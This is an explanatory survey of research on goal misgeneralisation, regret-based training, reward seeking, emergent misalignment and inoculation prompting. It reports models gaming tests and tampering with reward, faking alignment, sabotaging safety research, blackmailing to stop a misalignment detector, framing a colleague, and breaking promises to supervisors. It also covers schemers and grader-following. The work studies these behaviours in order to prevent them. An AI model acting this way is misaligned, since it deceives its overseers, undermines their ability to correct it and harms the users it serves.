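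An adversary that minimised return would choose mazes where walls block every route to the cheese. Every policy scores zero there, so the mouse would have nothing to learn. An adversary that maximises regret ignores these mazes because the mouse's regret in them is also zero. Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that training for the best worst-case return can produce goal misgeneralisation when some levels have a low maximum return.

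The guarantee is weaker if the agent can't tell which level it is in. For example, the delivery robot might have to turn left or right before it can see where the ward is. The ward is on the right in the first building and on the left in the second, and a wrong turn gives a regret of 4 in the first and 8 in the second. The minimax regret policy turns right with probability one third, which gives an average regret of about 2.7 in each building. If only one building in a hundred has the ward on the left, always turning right would have an average regret of just 0.08. A designer who trusts those odds would reasonably reject the minimax policy. If the robot can see the ward before turning, it can have zero regret in both buildings.

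### Searching for high-regret levels

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested both approaches in three gridworlds. They varied the share of distinguishing levels in the training mix from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, also tried 0 and 100%, and then tested the agents on distinguishing levels. The table shows roughly the share needed for training on randomly drawn levels to produce agents that pursued the true goal.

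| Gridworld | True goal | Proxy goal | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top left corner | 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | 1% |
| Keys and chests | Open chests | Collect keys | 10% |

Below these shares, the agents still did well on ordinary levels and scored highly on the proxy in levels that distinguished it from the intended goal, so they had kept their skills but learnt the wrong goal. In CoinRun, 2% had been enough, so the required share evidently depends on the task. A designer who doesn't know the proxy can't calculate that share in advance. Training for much longer helped only slightly with the dish.

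Alternatively, an algorithm can choose the levels. One method, prioritised level replay, keeps a store of levels and estimates the agent's regret on each. It regularly draws new levels from the training mix, keeps those with the highest regret, and trains the agent on the store. If it draws 1,000 levels for the corner mouse and ten are distinguishing, only those ten have high regret, so the mouse practises on them repeatedly. A second method, ACCEL, also makes small random edits to stored levels and keeps the edited versions with high regret.

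In the cheese-in-the-corner gridworld, all the regret-based methods worked when 1% of the levels in the mix were distinguishing, and some worked with fewer. ACCEL, given exact regret values, was robust in all three gridworlds at every share of distinguishing levels above zero, down to 1 in 100,000. In these runs, its edits could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues allowed such edits, ACCEL prevented misgeneralisation even though the original mix contained no distinguishing levels.

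Exact regret requires the best possible return for each level. The researchers computed this with a graph algorithm, which is possible in a small maze but not in most real tasks. Their more practical estimate is the highest return the agent has ever achieved on a level minus its current average return on that level. In keys and chests, this estimate made ACCEL perform worse than random training.

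A made-up level with ten keys and three chests shows how this can happen. If the agent mostly collects keys and has never opened more than one chest there, its best past score is 1. If it now opens one chest every time, its estimated regret is zero, although it could open two more. The algorithm then discards the level, even though training on it would correct the agent. Levels with many chests are more likely to produce a lucky high score, so they appear to have more regret. ACCEL's edits seem to have made this worse by producing more of the wrong levels.

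Training a second agent to find the highest return might give better estimates. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also argue that more capable AI systems would be better at finding or constructing high-regret levels, so the method could improve along with the agents it trains.

### When the right level is missing or its reward is wrong

The method assumes that the agent can train in levels that distinguish the intended goal from the proxy, and that the reward in those levels is correct. The designer doesn't have to know what the proxy is or which levels reveal it, because the method uses regret to find those levels.

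If the reward is wrong, training on high-regret environments can remove good behaviour. A patched robot that happened to learn "avoid the ward" does well in the building with the relocated ward, but its regret in that building is 2 under the training reward. The algorithm would select this building and train the robot until it turned right. Random training might have left the robot's policy error in place, cancelling the error in the reward. Adversarial training reduces policy error, so the agent's behaviour depends more on whether the objective is correct.

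If no distinguishing level is available before the agent is used, it may have to ask for help during use. Abdel Sadek and colleagues point to *Getting by Goal Misgeneralization with a Little Help from a Mentor* (Trinh and colleagues, 2024), which studies methods for an agent to detect that it is in an unfamiliar situation and ask an expert, at a penalty, which action is best. In the delivery example, a robot that would otherwise turn right gains from asking if the probability that the ward is on the right, multiplied by the loss of 8, exceeds the penalty for asking. If the penalty is 0.4, the robot should ask whenever that probability is above 5%.

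It is hard for the agent to recognise when to ask a mentor. A level can distinguish the intended goal from another goal without looking strange to the agent, and an agent that learnt to run right may have learnt nothing about coins. The CoinRun critic's estimates did not noticeably change when the coin was missing, so a warning based on them would probably not have worked. A warning that compares the whole image with the training images might detect the missing coin, but harmless changes in the scenery might also trigger it. Unlike training on new levels, this approach requires a mentor for as long as the agent keeps meeting situations where it should ask, unless it learns from the answers.

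### Does variety also favour reward seeking?

More varied training has looked helpful so far because it makes distinguishing levels more likely, but it may also favour strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, predicts this effect for a fixed amount of compute. The prediction comes from Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework the paper introduces to measure the training pressures that make a model's traits more or less common during reinforcement learning. The framework is meant to replace verbal arguments about which traits will spread with measurable quantities, so that researchers can act on whatever is making a bad trait spread.

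An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, shows how this could happen. It divides a model's attempts at a task into those that involve reasoning about how to get reward and those that rely on skills specific to the environment. If $p$ is the probability of the first kind, and $s$ and $l$ are the average rewards from the two kinds, the overall average is

$$ps+(1-p)\,l.$$

Gradient ascent on this average changes the log-odds of $p$ at a rate proportional to $p(1-p)(s-l)$. Reasoning about reward therefore becomes more common as long as it earns more than the local skill. Training also improves the local skill, and this growth stops if $l$ catches up with $s$. The outcome in a single environment depends on whether reasoning about reward becomes common before that happens. It is at a disadvantage if it starts out rare, because $p$ is then tiny and the growth is slow.

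More environments help reward seeking if it transfers between them and local skills do not. With a budget of 10,000 attempts, each environment's local skills get 1,000 attempts if there are ten environments, but only ten if there are 1,000. A strategy that transfers perfectly benefits from all 10,000 attempts in both cases. In the toy model, reward seeking wins above a critical number of environments. *Physics of RL* reports that this number rises as the starting probability of reward seeking falls, and that the relationship is nearly a straight line when both are plotted on logarithmic scales. So a low starting probability doesn't rule out reward seeking if training is varied enough.

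The starting probability still matters, which fits the persistence that Brown and Young found. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* uses a similar model to study how a language model's state before reinforcement learning affects the result, and describes "rich-get-richer" dynamics. The factor $p(1-p)$ has this effect among uncommon traits. If two traits bring the same advantage, one that appears in 10% of attempts gets a push about nine times as strong as one that appears in 1%.

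The toy model's conclusion holds only if reward seeking has an advantage at first and transfers at least as well as local skills. The model also treats every attempt as either reward seeking or not, though real reasoning may mix the two. Readers of *Physics of RL* pointed out that the model leaves out the training needed to acquire local skills. They argued that including it could let reward seeking prevail however rare it was at first, provided it transfers much better than local skills. But they also argued that training shouldn't favour reward seeking if it works only by drawing on local skills. Finally, they noted that arithmetic is useful in many environments without being a form of reward seeking, so the model's argument applies to general strategies as a class, not just dangerous ones.

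Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that a single goal that applies in every context may be reinforced in more circumstances. This could favour either a model that seeks reward for its own sake or a schemer, which seeks reward to serve a hidden long-term goal. But a schemer needs an extra step of reasoning to check that seeking reward still serves its goal. If the model never uses that step in training, it may lose it and become an ordinary reward seeker.

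Intended traits can generalise too. OpenAI mixed a small amount of data that rewarded beneficial traits into a model's reinforcement learning. The model became more truthful, more open to correction and less prone to reward hacking, including on tasks and grading methods that the training had not used. This happened even when the beneficial data came from a single domain.

The prediction from van der Weij and colleagues is consistent with the minimax regret theorem. The theorem limits a policy's regret on the available levels, assuming the reward there is correct. On those levels, an agent that seeks reward does exactly what the designer wants, so it can meet that limit as well as an agent that cares about the task. In Abdel Sadek and colleagues' terms, none of these levels distinguishes "get reward" from the true goal. The theorem leaves open which of these agents training is likely to produce,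 and the framework addresses that question.

A mouse that seeks cheese and a mouse that seeks reward behave differently when they can get reward without doing the task. Suppose a maze has a button that registers as cheese and is closer to the mouse than the real cheese. A mouse that seeks cheese has positive regret under the training reward, so an algorithm that searches for regret would select this maze and teach the mouse to press the button. Adding such levels helps only if the designer has noticed the button and corrected the reward. The corrected reward penalises pressing the button, but a mouse that seeks reward can learn to avoid that button and still look for others.

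The kind of variety matters as well. In the gridworlds, the levels differed but the task was always the same, so "go to the cheese" worked in every level. The mouse also received no information about how its reward was calculated. A language model may train on thousands of different tasks with different graders, and both "work out what the grader checks" and "do what the user asked" apply to all of them. Adding more tasks will not favour one strategy over the other unless some of those tasks reward the two differently. The evidence that language models learn to work out what the grader checks is mixed. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found that versions of OpenAI's o3 from later in training sided more with their grader, but vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, found no such effect in the open model Olmo 3.

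## What do language models trained on a flawed reward do outside training?

To train a language model by reinforcement learning, developers give it a prompt, have it write several answers, and score each answer with a grader. The algorithm then makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. Any grader's score is a proxy for what users want. For example, users want code that works, but tests check only a few cases. A model can earn full reward by writing a function that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected outputs, or a program that exits before any test runs.

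People then use the model for many tasks that have no tests. If it keeps cheating on new programming problems, it is doing what the flawed reward favoured. Its behaviour in a conversation about medicine, or with access to somebody's email, is harder to classify, because a reward for passing tests is undefined there.

### From cheating on tests to wider misbehaviour

Denison and colleagues (2024) provided early evidence that learnt hacking carries over. They trained language models on easy-to-discover reward hacks. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) report in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* that the models then used more severe exploits, such as tampering with their own reward, without further training, and that standard safety training did not prevent this.

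Betley and colleagues (2025) found a broader effect without using a reward. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, training it further on fixed examples, to write insecure code without warning the user. According to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), the model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. About 20% of its answers to a set of open questions were misaligned, and 65% when the prompts resembled the coding tasks. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. Fine-tuning on secure code did not produce it. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) repeated the comparison on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two large Qwen models, and fine-tuning on insecure code lowered the alignment scores of all four.

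Taylor and colleagues (2025) got emergent misalignment from demonstrations of harmless reward hacks, which suggests that it doesn't require malicious examples, such as insecure code that harms the user. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) reproduced this result in GPT-4.1 and found no such effect from control examples without the hacks. They even produced some misalignment with examples of odd taste, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos.

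MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) studied the case closest to real practice, reinforcement learning in coding environments that a model could exploit. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) summarises the results: models that learnt to hack also pretended to be aligned, sabotaged safety research and reasoned about harmful goals. Later safety training on conversations removed the misbehaviour from chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on tests where the model acted as an agent.

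Jose and Stastny reproduced the main effect in an open model, Llama-3.3-70B. They changed the tests for 103 programming problems to require wrong outputs, so the model could pass only by cheating. The system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation, included hints about the available exploits. In the runs where the model learnt to hack, it did so almost every time by the end of training.

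The models were then tested on tasks far from programming. In one, the model learns that a system for detecting misaligned AI is about to start operating, and the model has information it could use for blackmail to stop the launch. In another, the model works for a trading firm whose board will expand the AI trading programme if one more human manager breaks securities rules, and the model can fabricate the violation. On a combined measure of misalignment, the runs that learnt to hack scored between 0.25 and 0.36. Misalignment rose as hacking appeared, and runs that never learnt to hack showed no rise.

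No grader had rewarded blackmail or framing a colleague. These behaviours serve neither the flawed reward nor the true utility, so they come from how the policy generalised to situations that the reward did not cover. Yet training on the flawed reward led to them, since misalignment stayed low when Jose and Stastny trained the model on the same problems with the exploits closed.

### What decides how far it spreads

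Misalignment from narrow fine-tuning spreads unevenly across questions. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's internal activity on a test question, measured before the fine-tuning, partly predicted how aligned its answer would be afterwards. The effect of training therefore depends partly on what the model was like beforehand.

What a model does outside training also depends on the prompt. OpenAI once rewarded a chatbot for metaphors about creatures while it played a nerdy character, and it started mentioning goblins when it played other characters too. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses this case to study when a behaviour stays confined to the prompt it was trained under. The researchers fine-tuned two small open models on each of four behaviours, including mentioning goblins and hacking tests, using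 one of 15 system prompts each time. For each of the 120 resulting models, they measured how narrow the behaviour was by subtracting its average rate under other prompts from its rate under the training prompt.

Before training, Zhao and colleagues compared the model's internal activity under each prompt with its activity under no special prompt. The more the two differed, the narrower the learnt behaviour tended to be, with average correlations of 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B. They propose that every character a model plays shares a default persona, and that training under a prompt close to the default, such as "You are a helpful assistant", changes this shared persona, so the behaviour spreads.

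If this is right, later instructions will often fail to undo the change training made to a model's default behaviour. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, with no system prompt, to accept harmful requests. When they told it to refuse such requests, it still accepted 26.2%, whereas the original model accepted none. The hacking that MacDiarmid and colleagues observed also persisted when prompts forbade it.

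Whether a model learns to exploit its reward depends on the task as well as the model. Eshuijs and colleagues trained 11 open models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, to satisfy simulated users. Half the users were "gameable", meaning they gave high ratings to answers that pleased them but harmed them later. A separate model scored how much more each trained model encouraged harm, or flattered political views, with gameable users than with the others.

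| Environment | Correlation of model size with harmful exploitation |
|---|---|
| Life coach for people with personal problems | −0.84 |
| General assistant, asked about a harmful new habit | +0.81 |
| Political questions | +0.72 |

Larger models were safer as life coaches, where safe answers could also earn high reward, and more harmful in the other two roles. The life-coach prompts explicitly identified vulnerable users, but in the other roles the model had to infer vulnerability from the user's writing. Most standard safety benchmarks did not predict which models would become harmful. The harm scores come from training, so they show what the models learnt there, not how far that behaviour generalised.

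A model's behaviour before reinforcement learning also affects whether it learns to exploit a flawed reward. *Physics of RL*, the toy model of reward seeking, predicts that a strategy the model rarely tries will spread slowly. *Countdown-Code* (2026) found something similar in a task where models could edit both their solutions and the tests. Some models did not hack during reinforcement learning on their own, but a small amount of hacking in the examples they had imitated earlier was enough to start it. Models that could do the mathematics honestly then switched to the easier exploit.

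### Does the model follow its grader?

A model trained on a flawed reward might have learnt particular tricks, or it might have learnt to work out what the grader rewards. There is some direct evidence of the second behaviour in recent models. When METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to extract information about a secret test suite. Its detected cheating rate was the highest METR had recorded for any public model on that test set-up. But a model that cheats on tests may have no general tendency to seek what graders reward.

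It is hard to tell whether a model is trying to please the grader or the user, because both usually require the same answer. Stating a conflict between the two in the prompt doesn't work well, because capable models recognise it as a test. In one example from *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.5 recognised the test and submitted the code that users were supposed to prefer.

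Højmark and colleagues therefore changed what the model believed before testing it. They generated thousands of fictional documents, such as memos, news articles and style guides, about trivial points of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks. In these documents, a grader prefers the opposite of what users or OpenAI's leadership want or, as a control, what European Union law requires. They then trained the model to predict this text, much as it had learnt from ordinary documents. The documents never showed a model acting on these preferences, because the trained model could then have learnt the behaviour by imitation.

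They trained two copies of each model. In the first, the grader prefers a certain style and the other party prefers the alternative, and in the second these preferences are swapped. If the first copy uses the style at a rate $p$ and the second at a rate $q$, the measure is the difference in log-odds:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}-\log\frac{q}{1-q}.$$

A positive value means the model favours what the grader rewards. Log-odds keep an effect visible even when a style is already very common. A rise from 90% to 93% counts about as much as a rise from 50% to 60%, because both multiply the odds by about 1.5. In minimax regret terms, the documents make an ordinary programming task a distinguishing level, but only in the model's beliefs.

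The documents need to describe an opposing party too. In early trials they described one party at a time, and a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership adopted a style that EU law supposedly required, because it reasoned that the leadership would want to follow the law. Similarly, a model that tries only to please users might copy the grader's taste because it assumes users share it.

To check whether the test could distinguish models with different aims, Højmark and colleagues trained versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, to please the grader, the users or the leadership. The test could distinguish them in most cases, but the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four task sets. The original model already favoured the grader, and this version had learnt its new preference less well than the others.

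They then applied the test to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points of a reinforcement-learning run that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the later versions sided more with the grader, whichever party it conflicted with. Results changed comparatively little when the conflict did not involve the grader, so the models had not just become more responsive to authority in general. The increase in siding with the grader was clear on short programming problems and weak or uncertain on some more complex tasks.

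A further experiment looked at honesty instead of programming style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could then finish its task only by using it. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes grader rewards finishing the task | Believes grader rewards honesty | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
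| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

In both columns, the documents gave OpenAI's leadership the opposite preference to the grader's. The late version's honesty therefore depended heavily on whether it thought honesty would score well. Before this extra training, it already broke the promise at close to the 87% rate. It behaved as if it had always assumed that finishing the task was what counted, and its behaviour changed when it learned otherwise. The same pattern appeared in a second task, where the model could falsify figures in a report to a regulator.

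### What the test reveals about the model's goal

Højmark and colleagues define reward seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about the grader. Their results are good evidence that this dependence grew during the o3 run. The results also support Christiano's side of his argument with Turner, since training seems to have favoured a policy that chooses actions for the reward it expects.

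The definition does not distinguish a model that seeks reward for its own sake from a schemer. The two would behave alike in this test but differently once nobody was grading. The test also does not rank every influence on the model, because it compares only the parties the researchers chose. Most of the tasks were short and simple, and the model did not always recall implanted beliefs in complex ones.

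Training on documents may also have changed more than the intended belief. Højmark and colleagues did not broadly compare the models on unrelated tasks before and after this training. Differences between the sets of documents could favour one party over another, but they cannot easily explain a rise between versions that all received the same documents. The more serious limitation is that all the evidence about change over training comes from one run of one family of models, and vigji found no such effect in Olmo 3.

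Training that rewards hacking seems to make models more responsive to what a grader supposedly prefers. Redwood Research supplied two models that had learnt to pass coding tasks by editing the test files. The documents never mentioned this exploit, but these models responded to the grader's supposed taste in programming style much more than the original models did. On short Python problems, the average shift towards the grader's supposed preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5, another open model. Both models had therefore learnt something broader than how to edit test files, though how much broader evidently varied.

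### Asking for the bad behaviour

In inoculation prompting, developers add an instruction to the training prompts requesting the unwanted behaviour, then leave it out when people use the model. For example, if a reward favours passing tests by any means, developers can keep the reward and tell the model during training to pass the tests by any means. If the delivery robot understood instructions, the hospital could keep its faulty bonus and tell the robot during training to turn right. The hospital would hope that the robot learned to turn right only when told to.

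Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When every training prompt included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered other questions in English, still often in capitals. They then trained models on insecure code, reward hacks and odd tastes with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant", which greatly reduced emergent misalignment in all three cases. The models still learnt the narrow behaviour, including writing insecure code, because the instruction was to be malicious in general.

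Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) independently had the same idea, in a paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*. One of their experiments closely resembles CoinRun with the coin always at the end of the level. They trained Llama 3 8B to predict the scores of restaurant reviews, using only data in which reviews that mentioned ambience had high scores and all others had low ones. In the test they reversed this correlation. Ordinary training led the model to rely on mentions of ambience. Telling it during training that reviews about ambience score higher greatly reduced this reliance, and the best wording recovered most of the lost accuracy.

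In another experiment they trained a small model, Qwen-2-7B, entirely on programs that hard-coded the answer to a visible test. With two of the four inoculation prompts they tried, the model wrote correct programs more often after training than before. It had apparently learnt to follow instructions and write valid code from the hacked examples. Irrelevant instructions, such as a ban on the language C#, worked much worse, so using different prompts in training and testing does not fully explain the benefit.

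The method has also worked in reinforcement learning. Dubiński and colleagues report that it cut emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% in MacDiarmid and colleagues' experiments, and that Anthropic has begun using it to train its Claude models. In Jose and Stastny's environment, inoculated models hacked the tests but scored about the same on misalignment as models that had never learnt to hack. However, Golechha and colleagues (2026), who published their own environments for reward hacking, found no measurable benefit in the models they tested. The difference in environments may explain why their result disagrees with Jose and Stastny's.

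An inoculation prompt asks for the unwanted behaviour during training, so developers must know about that behaviour in advance. Small changes in wording can also matter a great deal. When Wichers and colleagues tried to stop a model from agreeing with users' wrong answers, the prompt "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked well, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made it much less effective. Preliminary experiments suggested that the protection weakens with longer training. In two of the six models they tested, inoculation also made the model more willing to misbehave on request. In reinforcement learning, a prompt that encourages hacking can make the model discover hacks sooner.

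### Why it might work

Tan and colleagues suggest that instructing a model to behave badly during training makes the bad behaviour less surprising, so training has less to change. As a simplified example, suppose a model hacks 1% of the time under ordinary prompts and 90% of the time when asked to, and training continues until it hacks 99% of the time. Training must multiply the odds of hacking by 9,801 without the instruction, but only by 11 with it. If the odds under ordinary prompts rise by the same factor as in training, the model trained without the instruction ends up hacking 99% of the time in use, and the one trained with it 10%.

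On this account, instructions that elicit more of the bad behaviour before training should protect better against it. Wichers and colleagues found correlations of 0.57 to 0.90 between elicitation and protection in four tests. The account also requires the model to understand the instruction. Tan and colleagues first taught a model that someone called Bob speaks Spanish, after which "You are Bob" inoculated it against Spanish. A similar attempt with Alice, who wrote in capitals, had a weaker effect.

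MacDiarmid and colleagues suggest that the model learns to associate cheating with bad character during its original training on human text, so learning to cheat makes it behave badly in other ways. On their explanation, an instruction that permits the hack removes this association. This is consistent with Betley and colleagues' observation that training on insecure code caused no broad misalignment on their tests when users had asked for the code for teaching purposes.

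Jose and Stastny tried to break the link between reward hacking and misalignment before reinforcement learning began. They trained Llama-3.3-70B on about 56,000 synthetic documents presenting reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses. The model then spoke favourably of hacking, defended this view in debate and approved of its own hacked answers. Yet after it learnt to hack, its misalignment scores were between 0.37 and 0.55, higher than in every run without the documents. When other documents linked hacking to ethical positions previously unconnected with it, the model adopted those positions after learning to hack. Jose and Stastny conclude that such documents can add an association but do not easily override an existing one.

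This result shows that a model's stated view of hacking is a poor predictor of how learning to hack will change the model. It does not refute MacDiarmid and colleagues' explanation, because the old association may have persisted despite the new opinions. The result is also a reason for some caution about Højmark and colleagues' method, which uses similar documents, although they observed the models' behaviour directly and did no further reinforcement learning.

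### Misbehaviour that returns with a cue

An inoculated model may have learnt to misbehave whenever its prompt resembles the inoculation prompt. Dubiński and colleagues call this conditional misalignment. They found it after inoculation and after two other common remedies: mixing good data with the bad training data, and training on good data after the bad. The table shows the share of misaligned answers to the same questions with and without a cue from training.

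| Model and training | No cue | With cue |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code and 80% good conversations | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4.1, same mixture | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4o, insecure code and then 10,000 good conversations | near 0% | 0.4% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code requested for teaching | near 0% | 7.1% |

The cue was an instruction to write the answer as a piece of text in Python for the first three rows, and a note that the request was for a course for the last. The last row shows that Betley and colleagues' apparently harmless teaching data had done some harm that their tests missed.

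Inoculated models can also show the trained behaviour in response to prompts that are harder to guess. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on a data set that makes it answer as Hitler when a question has a certain format. They inoculated it by adding an instruction to the training prompts to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. With no system prompt, models trained without inoculation claimed to be Hitler 31% of the time, while most of the inoculated models rarely or never did. Restoring the instruction raised the rate to nearly 100%. Some inoculated models also claimed to be Hitler when told to be funny when role-playing, or when told never to adopt unexpected characters. A different inoculation prompt mostly avoided these unintended triggers, and only close paraphrases of it brought the persona back.

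*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports the same difficulty when the cue is an invented word. Every prompt containing the word made the model more misaligned, and prompts that negated it often did too. These models' learnt behaviour seems to depend more on the cue's wording than on its meaning.

The most effective inoculation prompts may also be the riskiest. Dubiński and colleagues cite a small experiment by Joseph Bejjani (2026) in which the prompts that best prevented misalignment also triggered it most strongly when he used them again. That would make sense if inoculation partly makes a behaviour conditional on the prompt instead of preventing the model from learning it.

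Two features of reinforcement learning appear to reduce the problem. The model learns from answers it wrote itself, and it usually reasons before answering. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on obviously false replies to trivia questions, using an inoculation prompt throughout. When another model had written the replies, restoring the prompt made 21.6% of answers to unrelated questions misaligned. When GPT-4.1 had written them itself, the figure was 11.6%, and related or opposite prompts no longer had any effect. In an experiment on DeepSeek-V3.1, including the reasoning behind the false replies lowered the rate from 18.4% to 3.1%, though part of that fall came from the format alone. These experiments all used fine-tuning, so they only approximate reinforcement learning.

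Two papers propose repairs. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) further trains the model to give its ordinary answers when the inoculation prompt is restored. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) replaces the prompt with a small set of additional weights, in the hope that fewer ordinary phrases will act as accidental triggers.

### Generating under one prompt and training under another

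Inoculation in reinforcement learning uses the same prompt to generate answers and to train on them. Recontextualisation, which Azarbal and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses a different prompt for each step. The model writes answers under a prompt that discourages misbehaviour, and the training algorithm then updates the model as if it had written them under a prompt that allows misbehaviour.

| Method | Prompt for generating answers | Prompt for learning from them |
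|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | Ordinary | Ordinary |
| Inoculation in reinforcement learning | Allows hacking | Allows hacking |
| Recontextualisation | Discourages hacking | Allows hacking |
| Offline rewriting | Ordinary | Allows hacking |

Recontextualisation has an advantage at the first step, because the discouraging prompt should produce fewer hacks for the grader to reward. It then teaches the model to behave well even when the prompt permits misbehaviour. Tan and colleagues report that Azarbal and colleagues reduced the exploitation of flawed rewards this way without changing the rewards. The method relies on the model following the discouraging prompt. If the model hacks anyway and the grader rewards the hack, the benefit of the first step disappears.

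MacDiarmid and colleagues tried offline rewriting, in which they replaced the original prompt in finished episodes with one that permitted hacking, then fine-tuned a model on the result. The model was still misaligned, especially when acting as an agent, which shows that changing the prompt afterwards is not enough. Dubiński and colleagues see this as the same weakness they found when a model learns from answers it would not have given under the training prompt. Recontextualisation also creates this mismatch between prompt and answer, but the answers it pairs with the permissive prompt should be mostly good.

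*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) adds context to training examples by labelling them with the kind of evaluation they received, so that the model can learn how the strength of an evaluation relates to good behaviour. Developers could then ask the model for the behaviour it associates with a stricter evaluation than any that was practical in training. The evidence so far consists of two small experiments.

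### Correcting the reward instead

Inoculation removes the objective error in training by changing the task to fit the reward. A reward for passing the tests is correct if the prompt instructs the model to pass them by any means. The prompt that people actually use is then a new environment, in which training never specified what the model should do. Inoculation works best if the model behaved well there before training and training changes little outside the inoculated context. A robot that started with no behaviour of its own would gain nothing from inoculation, because leaving out the instruction to turn right would not enable it to find the ward.

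Correcting the reward trains the model on the behaviour people want, under the prompts they will use. In Jose and Stastny's experiments, closing the exploits and inoculating the model both kept misalignment low, but only closing the exploits stopped the hacking. However, someone has to find the exploits, and patching them one at a time can leave others open.

*IR³* (2026) proposes to find reward hacks by inferring a reward from the trained model's behaviour and separating the parts that reflect hacking from the rest. Developers could then retrain on the clean part alone, subtract a penalty for the hacking part, or cap hacking with a penalty that grows whenever it exceeds the cap. All three methods depend on separating the parts correctly. If a useful feature is misclassified as a hack, retraining will remove it, and if an exploit is left in the clean part, the model will still be rewarded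 for it.

Zhao and colleagues add a penalty to training that keeps the model's answers close to those of a reference persona, without changing the reward or the prompt. In their reinforcement-learning experiments, this cut reward hacking from between 42% and 55% to at most 0.2% under every prompt they tested, and the model kept its gains in accuracy. If the default persona matters as much as they think, the order of training matters too. They found that fine-tuning a model without a system prompt caused behaviours it later learnt under other prompts to spread more widely. An inoculation prompt might therefore contain hacking less well in a model that has already had several rounds of ordinary training.

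A model that has learnt to satisfy its grader is a harder case for any of these methods, because training cannot penalise the motive as long as the answers are good. Højmark and colleagues suggest repeating their test during training. A sudden rise in the model's tendency to choose what the grader rewards over what the developers want could be an early sign that the grader is rewarding something the model recognises as unintended, although nobody has yet shown that the test can detect this in time.
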